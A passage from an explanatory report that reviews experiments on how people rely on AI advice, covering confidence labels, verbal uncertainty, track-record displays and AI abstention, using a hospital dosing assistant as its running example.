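*Relative AI reliance* is the percentage of cases in which the doctor corrected their answer, out of those where they started out wrong and the assistant was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the percentage in which the doctor kept their answer, out of those where they started out right and the assistant was wrong. A doctor who always chose correctly between their own answer and the assistant's would score 100% on both. One who always followed the assistant would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, and one who never did would score the reverse.

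Final accuracy, the share of final answers that are right, matters most to patients. A label can greatly change trust and agreement without changing final accuracy.

### Better-calibrated trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found this. They recruited 72 people online to predict whether individuals in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw eight facts about each individual, such as age, occupation and marital status. After 20 practice rounds, they made 40 predictions, gaining 5 cents for each right answer and losing 2 cents for each wrong one. In each round, they made their own prediction, saw information from a model, and chose whether to submit their answer or the model's. They then learned whether their answer and the model's were right.

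Half of the participants saw the model's confidence, stated as the number of times out of 10 it was right about similar people. The researchers checked that these scores were well calibrated. They drew equal numbers of questions from five confidence bands between 50% and 100%, so uncertain cases came up more often than usual.

When participants could see the model's confidence scores, they switched to its answer much more often if its confidence was above 80%, whereas without the scores they switched about equally often at every confidence level. The scores had the same effect on participants who had to decide whether to hand the question over to the model without seeing its prediction. Participants calibrated their trust in this way with very little training.

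But the scores didn't improve final accuracy. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that participants and the model did poorly on the same questions. When the model's confidence was high, people mostly agreed with it already, so extra trust changed few answers. When its confidence was low, people were no more accurate than the model, so relying on their own judgment didn't help.

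A little arithmetic makes the explanation clearer. Take a group of yes-or-no questions that carry the same label. Let *D* be the share on which the person and the system disagree, and *q* the share of those disagreements in which the system is right. If a label changes the share of disagreements in which people switch by Δ*s*, and they can't otherwise tell who is right, final accuracy changes by

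$$\Delta s \cdot D\,(2q-1)$$

The change is small if disagreements are rare or if *q* is close to one half. Suppose doctors and the dosing assistant answer 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a dose is safe, and the labels push doctors strongly in the right direction.

| | "High" answers | "Low" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 60 | 40 |
| Disagreements | 6 | 18 |
| Disagreements in which the assistant is right | 5 | 10 |
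| Share in which doctors switch, without labels | 50% | 50% |
| Share in which doctors switch, with labels | 80% | 20% |
| Change in right answers | +1.2 | −0.6 |

Doctors now switch four times as often on "high" answers as on "low" ones, yet they get only 0.6 more answers right per 100. The labels slightly reduce accuracy on the "low" answers, because the assistant was still a bit more reliable than the doctors there. If the doctors had been right in 14 of those 18 disagreements, the same change in behavior would have produced 3 more right answers on the "low" questions and 4.2 more overall. So labels help most when the doctor knows things that the assistant doesn't.

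Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants an advantage over the model by withholding marital status, the most useful fact, from it and telling them so. This made no significant difference, but the model was 83% accurate on ordinary cases without marital status and 84% with it, so the participants gained hardly any advantage. The study also had only 36 people with confidence scores and 36 without, so it could have missed a small improvement in accuracy.

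In a second experiment, nine people saw a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the model's prediction. They switched about equally often at every confidence level, as did the people who had seen no extra information. The sample is tiny, but the result is a reason to doubt that explaining a model's prediction can replace showing a confidence score.

### What readers infer from wording and length

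Most chatbots show no confidence score, so users have to judge an answer from its prose. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people do this. Each of the 301 participants read a language model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The questions were either multiple-choice, on school and professional subjects, or short trivia. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's confidence, which they took from its token probabilities and did not show to participants.

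With the models' ordinary explanations, readers were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | AUROC of model's own confidence | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers also overestimated how often the models were right. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject did no better. On the GPT-3.5 questions, their calibration error was 0.289, compared with 0.292 for everyone else.

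In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and varied the length of the explanation. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest responses gave only the answer and the stated certainty. Readers trusted answers more when the stated certainty was higher, but they also trusted longer explanations more. The extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none). This is an argument for short answers in a dosing assistant, since a long explanation of how a drug works may make a wrong dose more convincing.

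Steyvers and colleagues then used their existing data to estimate what would happen if the wording always matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings in which a reader had happened to see "not sure" when the model's confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was medium or "sure" when it was high. In this subset, readers' estimates were much closer to the truth and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

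The participants given multiple-choice questions also had to answer them, and the matched wording didn't improve their answers. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't have a better one. A doctor who reads "not sure" next to a dose can look up the correct one, so this experiment may understate how much good wording could help in a hospital.

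The exact wording may matter too. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a model's wrong answers when those answers began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal version, along the lines of "there is uncertainty, but...", was less effective. Both phrases express about the same doubt, so a hospital can't assume that doctors will respond the same way to wordings its designers consider equivalent.

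### Six displays and 5,151 people

The largest recent experiment tested how people react to different ways of showing confidence and sources. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly and showed each of them a single screenshot of a chatbot answering one question, with one of six displays.

| Display | High confidence | Low confidence |
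|---|---|---|
| Nothing added | – | – |
| Text label under the answer | "high" | "low" |
| The same label in a separate chat bubble | "high" | "low" |
| Percentage | 85% | 30% |
| Source icons | – | – |
| Source icons with confidence wording | Experts or sources agree | Sources may disagree, so check |

The question was about caring for a houseplant, calculating the acceleration of a block, or dosing labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct answer to the labetalol question gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day, and the wrong one gave 500 mg twice a day. Real confidence labels are meant to be higher when an answer is more likely to be right, but the researchers varied the confidence level independently of correctness. A "high" label was therefore as likely to appear on the fivefold overdose as on the correct dose.

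Participants first rated how accurate the answer seemed, from 1 to 5. Among those who saw some sign of confidence, the average rating was 3.77 when confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low. The difference is real but only about a sixth of a standard deviation. Right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62, so an arbitrary label affected ratings about as much as the answer's correctness did. The researchers found no evidence that labels affected ratings of wrong answers less than ratings of right ones.

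The type of display mattered even less. Text labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages, but perceived accuracy did not differ reliably between displays. People rated the drug answers less accurate than the others, at 3.60 on average. Warren and colleagues suggest that confidence displays were also less effective for medical questions, but they found no significant interaction between topic and confidence level for perceived accuracy or trust.

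After participants learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust again, the differences between the six displays disappeared. Trust rose by 0.45 points on average if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong, and it fell most when a wrong answer had carried a high-confidence signal. Part of that larger fall may reflect a higher starting point, since high confidence had already raised trust. Still, it fits one interviewee's comment that a confident mistake would probably put them off AI altogether.

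Warren and colleagues conclude that cautious labels may be safer than bold ones. This is only partly convincing for a dosing assistant, because an overly cautious label can lead doctors to reject correct doses.

The experiment measures first impressions better than reliance. Each participant rated one screenshot, couldn't click on a source and made no decision. A doctor using the assistant every day might learn over dozens of questions that "high" answers were usually right. Participants couldn't learn this, because they saw only one screenshot and the labels were arbitrary. The results show that people respond weakly to an unfamiliar label, but not how they would respond to one that had proved reliable.

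### What people think "confidence" means

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine. All eight wanted to know how confident the chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant, and several changed their interpretation during the interview. Doctors could also disagree about what "85% confidence" means on a dosing answer.

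| Interpretation of "85% confidence" | What a doctor might do |
|---|---|
| The answer has an 85% chance of being right | Check it if the drug is dangerous |
| About 85% of the statements in it are right | Look for the wrong statement |
| About 85% of it comes from the cited source | Look for the part without a source |
| Most sources agree | Look for the source that disagrees |
| The system has already checked the answer | Skip the check |

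The last interpretation is the most dangerous because a label meant to help people decide when to check could make them think someone has already checked. One interviewee took high confidence to mean "you double-checked, you verified" and saw no need to check again.

Most of the interviewees preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact, although some found a number vague without an explanation of where it came from. In the experiment, however, percentages produced the lowest initial trust. Lower trust can be appropriate when answers are doubtful, but the result is a reason not to choose a format by asking people which they like.

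Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American AI users, 79% of whom said it was important to know when a chatbot is not confident about health advice. But asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common ways they checked answers. They more often searched online or looked at the sources. Several interviewees wanted sources too, though one admitted skipping them when rushed. The interviewees preferred displays that included a short quotation from a guideline, and people may be more willing to read a quotation than to open a link to the guideline.

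### Labels on answers, steps or words

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether labels on parts of an answer work better than a single label. Their 192 participants did not have medical jobs, and most were university graduates. Each answered eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with help from a language model that was right on four and wrong on four. They could also open links in the model's answer or search the web.

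One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a score. The last group saw individual words shaded red according to their token probabilities.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the model was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Final accuracy | Confidence in own answer (1–5) |
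|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% | 4.25 |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% | 4.09 |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 65% | 3.96 |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% | 4.16 |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading the words raised agreement by about 6 percentage points, but did so whether the model was right or wrong, so the benefit and the harm canceled out. Perhaps a page with only a few red words made everything else look safe. Some participants found the shading a useful guide to what to check, while others found it distracting.

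People who saw the step-by-step diagram were less sure of their own answers, yet they checked them less. They searched the web on 25% of questions, compared with 34% for people who saw no uncertainty information, and they opened fewer links. The study's figures for links are not fully consistent, so the direction of that difference is more reliable than its size. Villavicencio and colleagues think people treated studying the diagram as a form of checking. One participant said there was no need to verify because the tool had summarized all the key information.

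The remaining checks were more concentrated on the model's errors. People who saw the diagram searched on 34% of the questions the model got wrong and 16% of those it got right, while people without any uncertainty information showed no significant difference. This didn't raise accuracy, because many participants failed to correct the errors even after searching. A pharmacist would probably have done better with the same search results.

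These results can't be attributed to the level of detail alone, because the displays also differed in their type of graphic and the source of their scores. The word shading came from token probabilities, while the other scores came from the model's stated confidence. The researchers made some adjustment to the step-by-step scores but otherwise left the scores overconfident. This is realistic, but it means the experiment tested detailed displays of poor scores and doesn't show that accurate labels on each claim would fail in the same way.

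### Performance on similar past cases

The most promising display so far shows the system's track record on cases similar to the current one. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) draws on an experiment that compared five ways of describing an AI's performance to 272 participants. Showing this track record improved their decisions, especially when the AI was confident and wrong, but stating the AI's overall accuracy did not.

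A confidence score comes from the model, so it can reflect the same mistakes as the model's answers. If the model wrongly treats a children's dose as routine, it may report 95% confidence even though many of its earlier answers about children were wrong. A record of past outcomes would show those errors, which supports printing the success rate for children on the label.

The participants who made better decisions did not report understanding the AI better. Gurney and colleagues take this to mean that people learn when to rely on a system by seeing how it performs rather than from explanations of how it works. The finding also means that a hospital can't judge a display by asking doctors whether they found it helpful.

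Someone still has to decide which cases count as similar. An answer about an antibiotic for a child with kidney disease could have three different success rates, depending on whether the comparison is with the last 50 questions about children, about that antibiotic or about patients with kidney disease. A narrower group is more relevant but contains fewer graded answers.

### Dermatologists who ignored good advice

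Most of these experiments used people with little knowledge of the subject. Doctors can catch more of a system's errors, but they may also dismiss its correct advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) tested 223 dermatologists with an average of 15 years' experience. Each rated 24 skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, saw an AI's rating on the same scale, and could then change their own. The researchers told them that the AI was 80% accurate and showed them wrong AI ratings for 5 of the 24 lesions.

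The dermatologists' accuracy rose by only about one percentage point, from 64% to 65%. If they had accepted every recommendation, it would have been 79%. The gap between 64% and 79% comes from cases where either the dermatologist or the AI was initially right and the other was wrong.

| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | 139 |
| wrong | right | wrong | 1,245 |
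| right | wrong | right | 487 |
| right | wrong | wrong | 82 |

Dermatologists who had started out wrong took correct advice in only 10% of cases (relative AI reliance). Dermatologists resisted wrong advice in 86% of cases (relative self-reliance), largely because they ignored nearly all advice.

The scoring may exaggerate this a little, because ratings near the middle of the scale counted as wrong. A dermatologist could move toward the right answer and still be scored as wrong. But on average they moved only about a tenth of the way toward the AI's rating, which supports the same conclusion.

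More experienced dermatologists relied on the AI slightly less, but accuracy rose by about one point both for those with up to five years' experience and for those with more.

The AI's displayed ratings didn't help the dermatologists choose which advice to take. The researchers placed every rating at a random point 15% to 25% from one end of the scale, so correct and incorrect advice looked equally confident. Doctors who can't tell good advice from bad have some reason to stick with their own judgment, though here they would have done better to follow the AI.

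### Radiology residents who followed bad advice

Radiology residents in another experiment had the opposite problem. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 residents written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases and asked them to choose the next step, such as a biopsy or a routine scan a year later. Each report included an AI estimate of cancer risk, and about half of these estimates were deliberately wrong by at least 33 percentage points.

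| Share of correct management decisions | With a right AI estimate | With a wrong AI estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents, all cases | 77% | 45% |
| Early-stage residents, malignant cases | 92% | 48% |
| Advanced residents, all cases | 91% | 89% |
| Advanced residents, malignant cases | 88% | 96% |

The advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, were hardly affected. The early-stage residents made the wrong decision in about half of the cancers for which the AI estimated a low risk. They had some doubts about the AI's wrong estimates, but often not enough to keep them from making the wrong decision. Their median confidence in the AI was 4 out of 5 when its estimates were right and 3 when they were wrong, while the advanced residents' dropped from 5 to 1.

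The number on the screen was a risk of cancer, not the AI's confidence, so this experiment shows how doctors react to wrong advice but not whether a confidence label would have protected them. Every case included an AI estimate, so the fall from 77% to 45% combines the help from right estimates with the harm from wrong ones. Each group also had only ten residents, who read text instead of images.

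Some users of a dosing assistant will trust it too little and others too much. A consultant may dismiss a correct dose that differs from their usual practice, while a new doctor on a night shift may accept a wrong one. Averaging their results could hide both problems, so a hospital should report separate figures for overreliance and underreliance, for both senior and junior doctors.

### Why the results differ

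The dermatologists and the residents differed in more than experience, so comparing them doesn't establish that experts rely on AI too little and beginners too much. The dermatologists committed to an answer before they saw the AI's, which may have made them reluctant to change it, while the residents saw the AI's estimate along with the case. The AI was also wrong on about a fifth of the dermatologists' cases and about half of the residents'.

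The difficulty of the task matters as well, because it determines whether more reliance would help or hurt.

| Experiment | System alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues | 79% | 65% |
| Steyvers and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | 52% | 51% |
| Villavicencio and colleagues, no uncertainty shown | 50% | 66% |

Any display that made the dermatologists follow the AI more would have helped them. In the experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who always followed the model would have done worse than those who used their own judgment. A display that simply increases trust can therefore appear to succeed in one experiment and fail in another. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) compares how several forms of support affect accuracy, reliance and recovery from errors, and also reports that the results depend strongly on the task.

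The studies also differed in feedback. Zhang and colleagues told participants after every question whether the model had been right, so they could learn how far to trust a score of "8 times out of 10". But participants who got feedback without confidence scores never learned to tell the model's reliable answers from its doubtful ones. The dermatologists found out which recommendations were right only after the last lesion. Hospital doctors may never find out, because a patient can recover after a slightly wrong dose or get worse after a correct one. Showing doctors pharmacists' grades of earlier answers could supply some of the missing feedback.

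People's opinion of their own ability also affects how they use advice. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgment. Yet the same people made less effort when the AI was confident. A doctor could undervalue the assistant's advice in general and still stop checking doses with a "high" confidence label.

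Finally, a label's usefulness is limited by the accuracy of the score behind it. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), 126 people identified cities from photographs with an AI whose stated confidence was accurate, too high or too low. People misused the AI when it was overconfident and neglected it when it was underconfident, and both hurt the results. *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that high confidence made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations, while low confidence made them more likely to reject right ones. Participants also considered the AI more useful when it expressed high confidence, which gives a company a commercial reason to set its labels too high.

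In a hospital, the harm from deliberately exaggerating an AI's confidence would outweigh the benefit. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes an experiment in which people changed their answers far more often when the AI's confidence was 80% to 90% than when it was 60% to 70%. Exaggeration might therefore push people who undervalue good advice, as the dermatologists did, toward the right amount of reliance. But it would also affect the junior doctors who already follow wrong advice, and staff could no longer use a "high" label to judge how often the dose is right.

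## What people do when an answer is withheld

When the dosing assistant withholds an answer, the doctor still has to choose a dose. Selective error leaves these cases out, so a hospital can't use it to work out how many patients will get the right dose.

### From selective error to final accuracy

In the earlier example, a threshold of 0.9 let through 500 of 1,000 answers, and 480 of those were correct. Suppose doctors follow all 500 and decide the other cases alone, getting a share *h* of them right. The share of right doses overall is then

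$$\frac{480 + 500h}{1000}$$

If doctors get 80% of the withheld cases right, 12% of all doses are wrong, three times the selective error rate of 4%.

Of the 500 withheld drafts, 320 (64%) were correct. So if doctors always follow the drafts they see, *h* must be above 64% for withholding to produce more correct doses than showing every draft.

A hospital can't assume that *h* equals its doctors' usual accuracy, because questions that are hard for the model may also be hard for people. In the wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, people who saw no prediction correctly classified 66.3% of the photographs that the model got right but only 50.5% of those it got wrong, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

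People may also decide differently when they know that a system has abstained. Developers often estimate final accuracy by combining the answers a model shows with decisions people made without AI. This method works only if being told about an abstention doesn't change people's decisions.

### An experiment with 259 clinicians

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on 259 American clinicians, nearly all in hospital medicine. The cases came from 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), any combination of these or none. Clinicians had to decide whether to give antibiotics, diuretics or steroids, the standard treatments for the three conditions.

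The AI was an older kind of model that read chest X-rays and patient records. It gave each condition a score from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant the patient probably had it.

Every clinician first treated three patients without AI and then six with it. For those six, the researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to see a version that withheld some. In place of a missing score, the second group read that the model "defers to you". Before starting, they had to confirm that a score could be missing whether or not the AI rated the condition as likely.

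The researchers used the patients' true diagnoses to choose 28 of the 135 scores to withhold. They deliberately included a few correct ones, about 11% of the total, to imitate an imperfect system. A hospital couldn't do this for a new patient, whose true diagnosis isn't yet known. The experiment therefore tests how people react to abstention, not whether a real confidence score would identify the right cases to withhold. In the dosing example, 64% of the withheld drafts were correct.

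These are the treatment decisions for the conditions with those 28 scores.

| | No AI | Scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| False positives (treating a condition the patient did not have) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| False negatives (not treating a condition the patient had) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians' accuracy fell by 12 percentage points when they saw the mostly wrong scores, and withholding the scores recovered 5 of those points. All the improvement came from fewer unnecessary treatments. Clinicians missed needed treatments about as often when the AI withheld its scores as when it showed them, and significantly more often than with no AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

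Some clinicians probably took a missing score to mean "no", despite the earlier check. Alternatively, the conditions with visible scores may have come to mind more easily. Both effects are more likely when a system withholds only part of its output. If a dosing assistant filters out a low-scoring claim about adjusting the dose for kidney disease, the doctor could easily conclude that no adjustment is needed. It would be safer to state that the assistant has not assessed the effect of kidney disease.

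The researchers compared each AI group with the cases without AI but did not test the two groups against each other, so the 5-point gain could be due to chance. The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue may have affected those comparisons.

The researchers had also registered diagnosis, rather than treatment, as their main outcome. Diagnostic accuracy was 63% without AI, fell to 53% with the scores shown, and recovered to 62% with them withheld. False negatives rose from 39% without AI to 46% with the scores withheld, though not significantly, and false positives fell from 28% to 21%. So clinicians' diagnoses also seem to have shifted toward "no", which makes the treatment result more believable.

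Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the problem. Withholding raised missed treatments from 30% to 43% among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice, but only from 35% to 37% among those who had. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced group was older and included more physicians. The result is a reason to try training staff on what an abstention means, but it doesn't establish that training would work.

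### Telling people that the system has deferred

Abstention notices can also improve decisions. Bondi and colleagues asked 198 people whether each of 80 photographs contained an animal. Their system had deferred on all 80. The researchers varied whether people saw the model's prediction, the fact that it had deferred, both, or neither. Each person judged 20 photographs under each condition.

| Information shown | Accuracy |
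|---|---|
| Neither | 58.4% |
| Deferral notice only | 61.9% |
| Prediction only | about 57% |
| Both | about 59% |

(The last two figures follow from averages that the researchers report.)

Bondi and colleagues suggest that people took the notice as a sign that a photograph was difficult, so they looked at it more carefully. They did not measure time or effort, so this is a guess. Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better with the notice.

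The clinicians may have responded differently because their task was different. Each photograph involved only one question, so there were no other answers on display to make a missing one look like a "no". People can also spot a gazelle on the horizon by looking harder, but doctors can't recall a dose they never learned, so the dosing assistant's notice needs to include somewhere to find it.

### Withholding answers from people who don't need them

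A confidence threshold does not depend on who is asking. An answer with a 60% chance of being right could help a doctor who would be right 40% of the time alone, but mislead one who would be right 80% of the time.

In *Who Should I Trust*, Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023) built a system that compares a person's chance of being right with the AI's. They used the same kind of income-prediction task as Zhang and colleagues. Each of 293 participants first made 20 predictions alone. In the groups that later received AI help, software inferred the rules each participant seemed to follow, and the participant corrected them. The system then estimated the participant's chance of being right on a new case by checking how well those rules worked on similar cases with known answers.

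Participants then made 20 more predictions. The AI was right 70% of the time.

| Design | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 72.1% |
| AI's answer and its confidence | 72.0% |
| AI's answer and both parties' chances of being right | 75.8% |
| Person answers first if likelier to be right, then sees the AI's answer | 76.7% |
| AI's answer hidden if the person is likelier to be right | 75.4% |

Only the answer-first design did significantly better than showing the AI's confidence, although the other two new designs came close. When the answer was hidden, people were much less likely to agree with the AI when it was wrong, but they also missed some correct advice. When the system judged the person more likely to be right and the AI was right too, people did worse with the answer hidden than with either of the other new designs.

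This approach would be hard to use in a hospital. Each doctor would have to answer a set of test questions, and 20 questions would be far too few to cover the range of drugs. If the system overestimated a doctor's knowledge, it could also withhold a correct dose that the doctor needed.

Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, estimate more directly whether showing help improves the decision. For a case *x*, let *r*₀ be the chance that people decide wrongly without help and *r*₁ the chance that they decide wrongly with it. The value of showing the help is

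$$\mathrm{VoI}(x) = r_0(x) - r_1(x)$$

The assistant should show an answer only when doing so lowers the user's error rate. If it can help with only a limited number of cases, it should choose those where the error rate would fall most. Suppose doctors choose the wrong dose of a rare drug 40% of the time alone and 25% of the time with the assistant. That 15-point reduction makes the answer worth showing even if its confidence score is mediocre. If errors with a familiar drug rise from 5% to 8% when doctors see the assistant's answer, the assistant should withhold it.

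The first test of showing AI predictions selectively used records of people judging whether emails were fraudulent. Without predictions, people were about 79% accurate. Showing a prediction for every email lowered accuracy to about 76%, while a learned rule that aimed to show predictions for at most 30% of the emails raised it to about 81%. Showing predictions for the emails with the highest classifier uncertainty never did better than showing none, because help doesn't necessarily improve decisions on difficult cases.

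In two experiments with 545 people, participants either requested help themselves or received it when a learned rule decided they should. On noisy photographs, accuracy was higher with the rule (80%) than when people requested help themselves (77%). On emails, there was no significant difference (82% and 83%). People followed the advice on emails 96% of the time when they had asked for it and 85% when the rule supplied it.

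No group in these experiments saw help on every item, so the experiments don't show that withholding help is better than always showing an answer. When the rule withheld help, participants also saw a message that assistance was "not required", which suggests an easy case. When a dosing assistant abstains, the case is usually hard.

To estimate these values for doses, a hospital would need decisions that comparable doctors made with and without the assistant. It could collect them using invented cases, so it would not have to randomly withhold help from doctors treating real patients.

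### How abstention affects trust in later answers

When an assistant sometimes withholds an answer, people may treat the answers it does give differently. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had 455 people make eight personal-finance decisions. One group received AI advice on every decision. The other saw "No advice available" on two decisions that the researchers chose at random. Both groups then received the same kind of advice on the last two decisions.

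| Self-rated financial skill | Switched to the AI's choice, AI always advised | Switched to the AI's choice, AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top 30% | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

The difference between the two rows was significant, but the drop among less confident people was not on its own. People who considered themselves skilled also seemed to find the task less mentally tiring when the AI sometimes abstained. If doctors react the same way, abstention could help with the problem Küper and colleagues found in dermatologists, who ignored most correct advice.

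This result has two limitations. In the two cases where the system stayed silent for one group, it recommended a particular good option to the other group, even to participants who had already picked an equally good one. That may have annoyed confident participants and made them less receptive later. Switching also often meant exchanging one good option for another, so greater acceptance did not necessarily mean better decisions.

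Ma and colleagues saw signs of the opposite effect. Participants whose AI often hid its answers seemed to become skeptical of it. When the AI had low confidence but was right, they did worse than the group that saw its confidence.

The clinicians did not show this skepticism. For conditions whose scores the AI always displayed, they made the right treatment decision 83% of the time when the AI withheld other scores, 81% when it withheld none, and 76% without AI. This is the most relevant evidence for a hospital, but each clinician used the tool for only six patients.

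### Withholding an answer or showing it with a warning

The assistant could also show a low-scoring answer with a warning. Bondi and colleagues came closest to testing this when they showed people both the prediction and the deferral notice. Accuracy was about 59%, compared with 61.9% when they showed the notice alone, which favors withholding the answer.

But the researchers had chosen the photographs so that the model was right on exactly half of them. Their figures for predictions shown without a notice indicate how good a prediction would have to be to help. Seeing one raised people's accuracy by 5.1 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, showing predictions that are right with probability *p* would help on balance when

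$$5.1p > 8.7(1-p)$$

or when *p* is above about 0.63. By that standard, the assistant's "medium" answers, which are right 80% of the time, would be worth showing. The "low" ones, at 60%, would just miss, and those it now withholds, at 30%, would clearly fail.

This is only a rough guide for doses, because it comes from members of the public looking at photographs. Wrong predictions may also have more effect on people who are unsure. Bondi and colleagues found that seeing a prediction increased people's agreement with the model by an average of 11.6 percentage points when they had low confidence in their own judgment and 4.5 points when they had high confidence.

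If the doctor has to choose a dose either way, a higher penalty for wrong doses doesn't change the 0.63 figure, because changing a wrong dose to a right one gains as much as changing a right dose to a wrong one loses. The earlier threshold formula gave abstention a value of 0, which is too high if the doctor guesses instead of calling a pharmacist.

Showing people an answer may make them less likely to say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their AI nearly always got wrong.

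In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of questions without AI and 6% when they could consult it. In a later experiment, where the AI's answer appeared automatically, the share fell from 35% without AI to 1% with it. Small payments for right answers and deductions for wrong ones only slightly increased how often people with AI declined to answer.

Another of the experiments also measured confidence. Without payments, people who could consult the AI got fewer questions right than those who couldn't (10% versus 28%), but were more confident on average (76 out of 100 versus 30).

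A doctor who would otherwise have called the pharmacist might likewise accept a dose because it is on the screen. The participants saw answers with no warning, however, so these experiments don't show that a clear warning would fail. Still, a warning might not be enough, since in the experiments on visible labels, a "low" label often changed people's judgments only slightly.

Ma and colleagues' answer-first design is a possible compromise. The doctor enters a dose before the assistant shows its low-confidence answer with a warning. The doctor still judges independently and has a chance to catch a mistake. But this takes longer and is little use to a doctor who doesn't know what dose to enter.

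A button that reveals the withheld draft would be simpler, but doctors might rarely press it when it would help. In the experiments by Giacchetta and colleagues, people who could request help on up to 14 of 20 items asked for it on only about six, although the bonus rules slightly favored asking less.

On this evidence, the assistant should withhold an answer that is probably wrong, especially if a pharmacist is available. Giving the answer with a warning, or with the middle tier's instruction to check the source, makes more sense when the answer is right more often than the doctor would be alone and nobody else can help in time.

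### Delay, workload and missed correct doses

None of these experiments measured how long a patient waits for treatment after an AI abstains. The clinicians whose AI withheld scores took a median of 20 minutes to finish the whole survey, compared with 19 for the other group, but nobody had to wait for a pharmacist to call back. In septic shock, that wait could matter more than a modest difference in accuracy.

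The extra work depends on how many answers the assistant withholds and how long a person takes on each one. Bondi and colleagues estimate that their system would send about 1,000 of 109,000 photographs a month to people, who would need at most three hours to review them. They compare this with 302 hours to review every photograph at ten seconds each. But they also estimate that easy photographs take only one second, so the real saving would be much smaller, though still large.

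The dosing assistant would withhold answers to 500 questions at a threshold of 0.9 and 100 at a threshold of 0.5. If a pharmacist needs five minutes to answer each one, the work would take about 42 hours at the higher threshold and about eight at the lower.

Some patients will also get a wrong dose even though the assistant had drafted the right one. If doctors working alone get 20% of the 500 withheld cases wrong, and the assistant's drafts are right in 64% of those, this happens to 64 patients. The true number is probably lower, because people and models tend to make mistakes on the same cases. A hospital can count these patients by having pharmacists compare the withheld drafts with the doses doctors gave.
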